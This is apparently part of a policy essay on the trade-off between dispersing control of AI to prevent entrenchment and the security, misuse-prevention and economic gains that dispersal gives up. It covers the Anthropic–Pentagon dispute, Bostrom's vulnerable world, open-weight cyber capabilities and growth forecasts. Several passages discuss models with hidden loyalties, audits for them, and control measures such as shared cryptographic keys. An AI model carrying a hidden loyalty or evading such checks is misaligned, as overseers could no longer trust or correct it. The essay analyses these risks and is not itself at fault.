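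Anthropic replied that it had no such power, because it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could enforce its limits only through the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Anthropic refused autonomous warfare because it considered Claude not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It refused mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

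The two courts reached different results, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, but made clear that the Pentagon could still switch to other AI suppliers (Lin 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. She also noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a contract the day after the Pentagon declared the company a risk.

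On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law concerned deliberate subversion and deceit, and did not apply to a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

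Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the same court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, report that an appeal in the California case was pending in October. The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force.

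The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that soldiers using Maven, a military system from Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that he got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But he blamed the government's platform, on which he could not build AI agents or connect the AI to his email, so his complaint is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse.

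If the last of the work moved on schedule, the switch took about seven months, and the Pentagon could use Claude for much of that time. The Pentagon could have avoided the switch by accepting the limits, so even this loss was not strictly due to the precaution. It would then have had to do without Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, and no public figures show how much security it would have lost. The judge in California noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation it had questioned. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but competitors will have picked up some of that business, so the loss to the country is smaller.

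The ease of the switch also shows that one supplier's refusal offers little protection. A government can often go to another supplier if its current one prohibits something it wants to do, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Henderson warned that any replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk a designation of its own. A law that bound every supplier would give much stronger protection, but it would also sacrifice more security if a rival's autonomous weapons turned out to work well, since the army could not get such weapons from any supplier.

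Buying AI models from several suppliers would serve both military readiness and precaution against entrenchment. Michael told reporters that, whatever one thinks of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. Forethought recommends several suppliers to stop a hidden loyalty from spreading through the whole army.

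### Two routes to entrenchment

Foreign conquest and domestic dictatorship could each put a very small group in charge permanently, though the security argument treats them as separate dangers. An autocracy could overtake the democracies and dominate them, or the leader of a democracy could join forces with a leading AI company and stay in office permanently. A precaution that makes one of these outcomes less likely can make the other more likely.

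Suppose, for illustration, that under concentrated control the chance of entrenchment is 8 percent from a democratic leader and 8 percent from a rival autocracy. Dispersal halves the first risk to 4 percent, but it weakens the country and raises the second to 10 percent. The total falls from 16 percent to 14, so dispersal is still worthwhile. If the risk from the autocracy rose to 13 percent instead, the total would be 17, and dispersal would make entrenchment more likely. Maximin gives the same answer in both cases because the worst outcome is the same. Forethought asks whether people should prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and finds the trade-off very hard.

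Fortunately, many measures affect mainly one of the two routes. The table gives rough judgements.

| Measure | Danger from a democratic leader and an AI company | Danger from a foreign autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging developers into a national project | Higher | Unclear |
| Protecting several companies against espionage | Little change | Lower |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Lower | Little change, or lower if they catch foreign sabotage |
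| Briefing opposition legislators | Lower | Little change if few people attend |
| Keeping advanced AI out of the army | Lower | Higher |

A government could reduce both dangers by adopting the three measures in the middle of the table together. The hardest choices concern the army, because robots that obey one person make a coup much easier, but an army without robots may lose to one that has them. Adopting Forethought's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and buying the robots' AI from two developers, would reduce the risk of a coup without disarming the country.

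## Forgone coordination against catastrophic misuse

Only a government or a very large company could build an army of robots. But if AI enabled one angry person to make a weapon that kills millions, deterrence would not help much, because such a person may not care about surviving. One response is to let a single body control the most dangerous abilities. If nothing else works, keeping AI dispersed means giving up protection against mass murder. That loss is far more serious than slower tax collection, and is a catastrophe to be weighed against the risk of entrenchment.

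### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

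Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make one from glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might have closed its physics departments, but some of their students would have worked out why. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, live without glass or electricity, and submit to constant surveillance.

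Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very different motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

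He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass and batteries |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear war that the first to strike would survive |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | A much worse form of global warming |
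| 0 | Responsible people cause an accident that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could contribute to more than one of these types. Bostrom mentions it among the technologies that might tempt a state to strike first, and he worries that a race to build superintelligence could push a developer to launch a system before it is safe. The argument for a monopoly mostly concerns type 1, where AI helps a terrorist do what once took a team of experts.

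### Policing, world governance and their price

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He has little hope for the first two as general solutions. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours holding back especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

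Changing motives would not help much if a handful of attackers is enough. Suppose that 100,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that the number needed to do it is between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of these people to give up the idea would reduce the danger by only about 6 percent. Bostrom reasons similarly and suggests 5 or 10 percent.

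That leaves policing and governance. Police would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. If a single pathogen could kill billions, every country would need this kind of policing, so some institution would have to be able to compel the countries that refused.

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. AI software analyses the video and sound it records and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion. He does not say when the price might fall that far, but he thinks the system could then pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary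 crimes.

Gardiner suggested that people might care little about 2 percent of world production when the alternative was a possible climate catastrophe, so by his standard the $1.1 trillion is no obstacle. But that figure leaves out the loss of privacy and the danger of tyranny.

Bostrom describes those dangers himself. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unusual ways of life. People who know they are on camera might become bland and guarded. A world government could fall under the control of a bad ideology or a special interest group, and that control could become entrenched worldwide if the government then forbade the experiments that could reveal a better system.

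He also warns against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a reliable surveillance system takes years to build, while a discovery could spread in days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but this would make oppression easier for whoever later switched it on. Requiring several independent parties to approve its operation could reduce that risk.

Bostrom offers one reason in favour of all this, to be weighed against others he deliberately leaves out, and does not conclude that the world should build any of it. He says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Defenders of dispersal cannot dismiss his worry merely because it is unquantified, since their own fear of entrenchment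 is unquantified too.

### The case for a single holder

Bostrom says one superpower could in theory supply the missing governance by becoming dominant enough to impose safety measures on everyone else. A supporter of concentrated AI can argue the same about a single project. If only that project has a system that can design pathogens, it can vet every user, refuse dangerous requests and stop others from building anything similar.

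The arithmetic seems to support this. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous ability has a 1 percent chance each year of letting it reach someone who will use it to kill, and that these failures are independent.

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one fails in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Five holders are nearly five times as likely as one to have a failure, which matters a great deal if a failure means a pandemic. But going from one holder to five adds only about 4 percentage points to the risk, while going from five to a thousand adds 95. Most of the protection comes from keeping the number of holders small, which is still possible with several vetted developers.

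The table also assumes that a single holder is no more likely to fail than each of the five, although a merged project would attract more determined thieves. It leaves out the holder's own power to do harm, and it assumes that the project is the only holder. The project could ensure that only by preventing every other country and company from building similar systems, so ending proliferation would require power over foreign governments as well as control of AI at home.

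### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not be deterred by punishment. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The figure is a guess, but the true number is not zero, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

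People who want destruction also need the means to cause it, however. If one in a thousand of those 8,000 people had the skill and equipment to build a biological weapon, eight people could build one, and if AI raised the share to one in ten, 800 could. AI could therefore make the world much more dangerous even if no more people wanted destruction. But advice from AI would not be enough if equipment and materials remained hard to get. Many terrorists also have goals besides destruction, such as gaining territory, that a pandemic that killed their own supporters would not achieve.

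The number of would-be destroyers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly turns into oppression and oppression radicalises more people, which then seems to justify more surveillance.

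A novel is weak evidence, even alongside the historical scholarship on totalitarianism that Ćirković cites. The arithmetic about motives also weakens his argument, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the danger by only a few percent, doubling it should not add much either. Oppression would have to multiply their number many times to outweigh the benefit of surveillance that worked. His argument is stronger against surveillance that works badly, because such surveillance could still radicalise people but would stop few of them.

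Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could see which ones lead to a black ball and avoid them. Such a map would not need a world police force, but it might show terrorists where to look, since, as Bostrom points out, risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

### Depending on one guard

A single holder would also be a single point of failure for defence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and police may need it to stop assassins who use drones.

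Cotra worries about one company pulling far ahead, which could happen quickly once AI speeds up AI research. Other systems might then be unable to defend against that company's, and the police and the army would depend on the company for protection, even from the company itself.

A government monopoly would have the same weakness, because the body meant to prevent mass destruction would carry it out if the ruler decided to. Bostrom mentions that a ruler might be willing to kill much of his own population to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but AI police and robot workers might remove both restraints. He adds that in many such scenarios a ruler would have less reason to kill, since AI police could keep him in power anyway.

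Cotra also sees drawbacks to dispersal. Keeping several companies level is difficult, and a closer race leaves less time to make systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would need to check that companies meet both requirements.

Selling the strongest models to anyone would prevent secret advantages, but it would also make dangerous abilities available to any buyer. Giving defenders the hacking skills first, as Forethought suggests, would reduce that problem.

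### Is a monopoly still possible?

No one can monopolize AI hacking skills now, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

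Other measurements give similar results. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the average lag at four months for the period from January to May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that in early December the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

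Merging American developers would not close this route, because the leading open models are Chinese. A monopolist would have to persuade or force companies in another country to stop publishing. Those companies may sometimes hold back by choice, as Z.ai did when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, which Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Governments could also agree to restrict the most dangerous releases, which would limit the number of holders without reducing it to one.

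The lag still has value. An ability that appears in a closed model today will probably be available to everyone in about half a year, so defenders know roughly how long they have to prepare. If a much more dangerous ability appeared, six months might be enough to repair important software, but probably not to develop a new vaccine and distribute it worldwide.

### Three arrangements for one dangerous ability

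If a new AI model could find flaws in hospital software, one body could keep the model and repair the flaws itself. Alternatively, several developers could build such models and give vetted defenders early access. Or developers could release their models to everyone while governments and companies spent heavily on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

| | One controlling body | Several developers, vetted access | Wide release, strong resilience |
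|---|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse the model at first | The body, or a thief | Developers, approved users or thieves | Anyone |
| Who can look for flaws first | The body | Approved defenders | Defenders and attackers together |
| When an open model catches up | Hospitals depend on repairs the body has made | Defenders have had months to prepare | Little changes |
| Danger of entrenchment | Highest | Lower, if developers check one another | Probably lowest |

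A single body would give attackers the fewest openings at first. But it would have to find and fix flaws for thousands of organisations, which would have to trust it. It might also keep some flaws secret to use for spying. Once an open model caught up, any hospital the body had not reached would be exposed.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 were close to the vetted arrangement. In April the company released Claude Mythos Preview with strictly limited distribution, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, and it later released two versions of the successor, both using the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had conservative safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and went only to a small group of partners, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By November, organisations in cybersecurity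 or biomedical research could apply for the next version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

Anthropic's partners had a head start of only about five months. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one.

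Vetted access also gives the developer power over who can defend themselves. A large bank is more likely to be approved than a rural hospital. Safeguards on the general version also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page mentions an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives. Independent regulators could set the access rules to keep companies from using them to reward friends or exclude critics.

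Critics think restricted access has already failed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren thinks the agencies believe that nobody can now limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and he agrees. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions forever, but the few months of preparation they allow can still prevent many attacks.

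The case for resilience starts from a similar forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on controlling models. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses ways to improve resilience without restricting what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

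British evidence from November supports them. The National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

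Good practice takes time, though, and AI is reducing the time available. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that October brought so many disclosures of serious flaws that people called it "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

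Organisations also adopt new tools slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that in some safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One reason is that complex models can fail unexpectedly, as when a hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. This caution protects patients from bad software, but it can leave a hospital without good defences while criminals adopt the newest model at once. Resilience therefore works best alongside a period of restricted access, which gives slower organisations time to catch up.

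### Biological misuse

Resilience is harder to achieve against disease than against hacking, because a company can repair a flaw in its software overnight but nobody can protect eight billion people from a disease that quickly. There is also less public evidence on AI and biological weapons than on AI and hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. The non-profit SaferAI tested the model on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

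These tests show that the model will answer, but they do not show that an amateur could turn the answers into a weapon, which would also take materials and practical skill. GLM-5.2 was not the most capable model available, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so a stronger open model could be more dangerous.

Some of the best protection may lie outside AI. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that individuals need not own DNA synthesis machines. These measures could stop an attacker no matter which AI model had advised him. They would concentrate one dangerous service in a few companies, but would not give those companies control of the army or the economy. Ordinary biologists would face some paperwork and perhaps a delay.

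### A coalition with an end date

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a way to get the benefits of coordination without permanent rule. The first project to build AGI might quickly develop superintelligence and become a de facto world government. The paper argues that, if so, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than for a company or a single state. The coalition would govern for a fixed term and then renegotiate its structure, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could take over by rapidly increasing its population.

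Forethought presents the note as work in progress and says only that these features become more desirable if a world government is a serious possibility. Several governments could resist one member that turned authoritarian, and they would represent far more people than a dictator. Representing 100 million citizens instead of one ruler is a hundred-million-fold increase, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to everyone adds only about another tenfold. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. People outside the coalition might still object to being ruled by a body they did not elect, even a democratic one.

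The coalition would not end misuse by itself. Forethought recognises that countries left outside might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the project. It proposes giving them major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Even if this worked, companies in those countries could still publish open models. To stop that, the coalition would need an agreement with the countries or enough power to coerce them.

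The time limit is the weakest part of the plan. Forethought calls for a "binding agreement" but does not say what would make it binding once the project was stronger than everyone else. Unlike Intelsat, a superintelligent project could perhaps disarm its members, and no court would then be able to enforce the end date against it. Forethought notes that other countries could threaten to withhold parts needed to make advanced chips as a check on the project, but this threat would not work against a coalition that included the whole supply chain.

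Enforcement would have to begin before the project became dominant. Each member could hold part of the cryptographic key needed to run the system, which would stop unless enough members renewed their consent. Independent teams could train the system to refuse orders after the end date and test whether it would. Members could keep their own armed forces and AI developers. Any of these safeguards could fail if one government secretly copied the model or gave it a hidden loyalty.

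The default when members cannot agree on a new structure also matters. If the old structure continues, a country that benefits from it can block every proposal. If the shared system shuts down, all members have a reason to compromise, but the world might lose its protection in the middle of a crisis. Renewing only the emergency functions for a few months at a time would reduce both problems, but a coalition strong enough to police the whole world might be strong enough to ignore the deadline.

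### What dispersal gives up

Refusing a single controller gives up very little protection against hacking. Open models follow within months whether or not American developers merge, and several developers can give defenders early access as well as one can. But refusing all control would lose the defenders' head start.

The loss could be larger for biological weapons. Five developers may each apply a different standard, and an attacker can go to the most careless developer. A law setting one minimum standard for all of them, together with checks on laboratory suppliers, would recover much of the protection without giving anyone a monopoly. Neither the law nor a national monopoly would bind foreign developers.

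A true black ball would be much worse. If one person could kill billions with materials available everywhere, early access and good laboratory rules would not be enough, and the world might need the kind of policing Bostrom describes. Dispersal would then give up something essential, and its worst outcome would no longer be acceptable. A national AI project would also be insufficient, because the policing would have to reach every country.

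Nobody knows whether such a technology exists. Until there are signs of one, restricting development to a few vetted developers leaves more room to change course than a monopoly or unrestricted release would. This advantage is limited, given Bostrom's point about timing, because new controls may take years to build. Governments could prepare narrower controls now, such as screening DNA orders and monitoring disease outbreaks, because these would help against many biological threats without giving anyone the means to rule.

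## Forgone economic gains

AI could make people much richer and healthier, and a precaution that slows it down would postpone those benefits. Nobody knows how large they will be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade. The forecasts range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, and by 2035 the lowest and highest differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

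### Why the forecasts differ so much

The lowest forecasts come from economists who think AI will be good at only a small part of the work people do. Daron Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough, where the right answer depends on context and may stay unclear for a long time. He expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output. Anton Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will handle harder ones as developers add computing power and data. His scenarios include growth of 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers reports a 25-fold difference between the two economists' growth figures, but it compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's figure for one, so the annual difference is about 250-fold.

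Economists also disagree about how fast organisations will adopt AI that works. A hospital that wants to use software to read scans, for example, must first satisfy device regulators, insurers and liability lawyers. The highest forecasts assume that AI will also do research. The number of researchers would then grow with the number of chips instead of the population, and each discovery could speed up the next.

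In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent a year, about half a point above the usual medium-run forecasts. The economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Their reasons included the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy.

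| Forecast | Effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | AI helps with few tasks, mostly easy ones |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Output 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075 | AI raises output but barely changes its long-run growth |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4 to 1.3 extra points a year in the countries most exposed to AI | Organisations adopt AI gradually, and some industries hardly benefit |
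| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues (2026) | Total growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI advances rapidly | Slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips limit growth |
| Korinek's fastest scenario (2024) | Total growth of 18 percent a year | AI learns to do ever harder work |
| The most explosive forecasts | Up to 30 extra points a year | AI automates research |

The surveyed experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so further progress in AI may not narrow the range of their forecasts much. A government weighing precaution therefore faces deep uncertainty about both the economic gains and entrenchment.

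### Effects so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI has had only small effects on overall productivity. They attribute most of the recent pickup in American productivity growth to causes older than generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from all causes combined.

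The signs are stronger in some places. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also reported gains, but the measured gains were smaller. Most of their firms used AI, but not deeply.

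Building AI has added more to GDP than using it has. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, and AI investment contributed a lot. But Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of this investment went on imported goods, so its net contribution was smaller. Spending on a data centre also counts towards GDP before anyone benefits from the work it does.

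On today's figures, a year's delay would cost very little, but that could change quickly. Carollo and colleagues think that large, lasting productivity effects are likely and that AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the coding tools that AI researchers use.

### How much depends on concentration

Most of the range between 0.1 and 30 points does not depend on who controls AI. For example, whether AI can diagnose a cough depends on the technology, and whether a hospital buys it depends largely on regulators and insurers. Concentrating control matters most for automated research, because a project with pooled chips might achieve it sooner.

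Scale helps most in training. A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and a single leading model can need tens of thousands of connected chips in one data centre. If five developers each train one, society pays five times for systems that do much the same work. The developers also keep their research secret, so they repeat one another's failed experiments.

But pooling chips gives a one-time gain. If five developers with equal numbers of chips merge, the new project has five times the computing power each had before. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods triple models' efficiency each year. At that rate, the merger is worth about a year and a half of progress. If the merged project only doubles its efficiency each year, because fewer independent teams are trying new ideas, developers that had stayed separate would overtake it after about four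 years.

A single seller can also charge more. The extra that customers pay is only a transfer to the seller, but the higher price also leads some people to stop buying, which benefits nobody. Suppose 100 million people might subscribe to an AI service, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. Serving each subscriber costs $20 a month, and training costs each developer $2 billion a year. A monopolist would maximize its profit by charging $60 a month. Assume that competition among three developers would lower the price to $30.

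| | One seller | Three competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $60 | $30 |
| Subscribers | 40 million | 70 million |
| Training cost per year | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Yearly benefit to customers and sellers, after all costs | $26.8 billion | $31.8 billion |

The competitors spend an extra $4 billion on training, but society is still $5 billion better off because 30 million more people use the service. If training cost each developer $5 billion, society would be slightly better off with the monopoly, and three competitors also could not cover their costs at $30. The economic case for dispersal therefore weakens as training gets more expensive, and it is much stronger for a few developers than for dozens.

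A public project that charged only the $20 serving cost would yield more than both arrangements, with a yearly benefit of $36.4 billion. This is the strongest economic case for concentration, but it depends on the project continuing to sell cheaply and improve its product without competitors forcing it to. Letting several companies sell access to the project's models would restore some competition, but Forethought warns that the project could later end this arrangement, because its survival would not depend on keeping it.

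The actual market lies between these cases. Carollo and colleagues report that a handful of companies dominate the development of large models in the United States. In March 2026 fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models, though these have become much more popular among heavy users who look for cheap models. None of this shows what a merger would do to prices or research. But several developers already exist, so a rule that kept them separate would not break up an efficient monopoly. Good open models would also limit what a merged company could charge.

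High prices would hurt poorer countries most. Many emerging economies mainly consume imported digital technology, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), so they would pay a monopolist's prices without sharing in its profits.

### A two-year delay

Other precautions, such as audits and access rules, mostly cause delay. Suppose AI raises the growth of consumption from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, and a precaution postpones this by two years. People miss 8 points of growth in each of those years, or 16 in all. With continuous compounding, they consume about 15 percent less at every later date than they would have without the delay, and reach each later level of consumption about 19 months late.

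How much this matters depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists model this with a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into a measure of wellbeing. Two common ones are log(c) and −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Offered a bet that would either double or halve her consumption, a person with logarithmic utility would be indifferent at even odds, while a person with −1/c would need a two-in-three chance of doubling to take it.

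With logarithmic utility, a 15 percent cut in consumption lowers utility by the same amount however rich people are, so the delay lowers utility by 0.16 every year forever. If utility is instead −1/c, where c is consumption, the yearly loss is about 0.17 divided by what consumption would have been without the delay, so it shrinks towards zero as people grow richer.

| Years from now | Consumption without the delay | Consumption with the delay | Yearly loss, logarithmic | Yearly loss, −1/c |
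|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 148 | 126 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

Summed over all time, the logarithmic losses grow without limit. The others total about 1.6, on a scale where a year of unlimited wealth is worth 1 more than a year at today's consumption. By that measure, the loss from the whole delay is smaller than the gain from two years of unlimited wealth.

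Whether people care little about the gains therefore depends on how fast this function flattens out, which is its curvature. If utility is −1/c, doubling today's consumption is worth as much as all later growth combined. Hubin said Rawls would have to assume something very like this, and doubted that anybody values things that way. People who do would lose little by waiting two years. The loss is not small for people with logarithmic utility, though they might still accept it to avoid permanent dictatorship. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a related result by the economist Charles Jones, who asked how long a society should run AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer is highly sensitive to the same curvature.

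The steeper function is less reassuring for the poor. If AI would have raised everyone's income at the same rate, someone who consumes a tenth of the average loses ten times as much welfare from the delay in any given year as someone at the average. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to 80,000 Hours.

The example is also extreme because it assumes that consumption grows by 10 percent a year forever. If the boom lasted 20 years and growth then returned to 2 percent, the people who started late would catch up two years after the boom would otherwise have ended. Electricity and computers followed roughly this pattern, making economies permanently richer, though growth later returned to its usual rate. Some forecasts combine a one-off gain with a lasting increase in growth. In a 2023 scenario collected by tecunningham (2025), AI adds 18 percent to productivity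 over ten years and one percentage point a year to growth after that. Postponing the extra point by two years would leave people about 2 percent poorer.

An audit that held up AI's benefits by six weeks would cost less than 1 percent of consumption in the original example. It would cost nothing if the developer was waiting for something else, such as a power supply for its data centre. But short delays can add up if each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose a generation takes 26 weeks to build, and developers have to wait six more weeks for an audit before they can use it. Every cycle would then take 32 weeks. Growth would fall from 10 percent to about 8.5, and the loss would grow every year. Letting developers use the unaudited system in the meantime would avoid this loss, but a hidden loyalty could then pass into the next generation before anyone had looked for it.

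### People who die waiting

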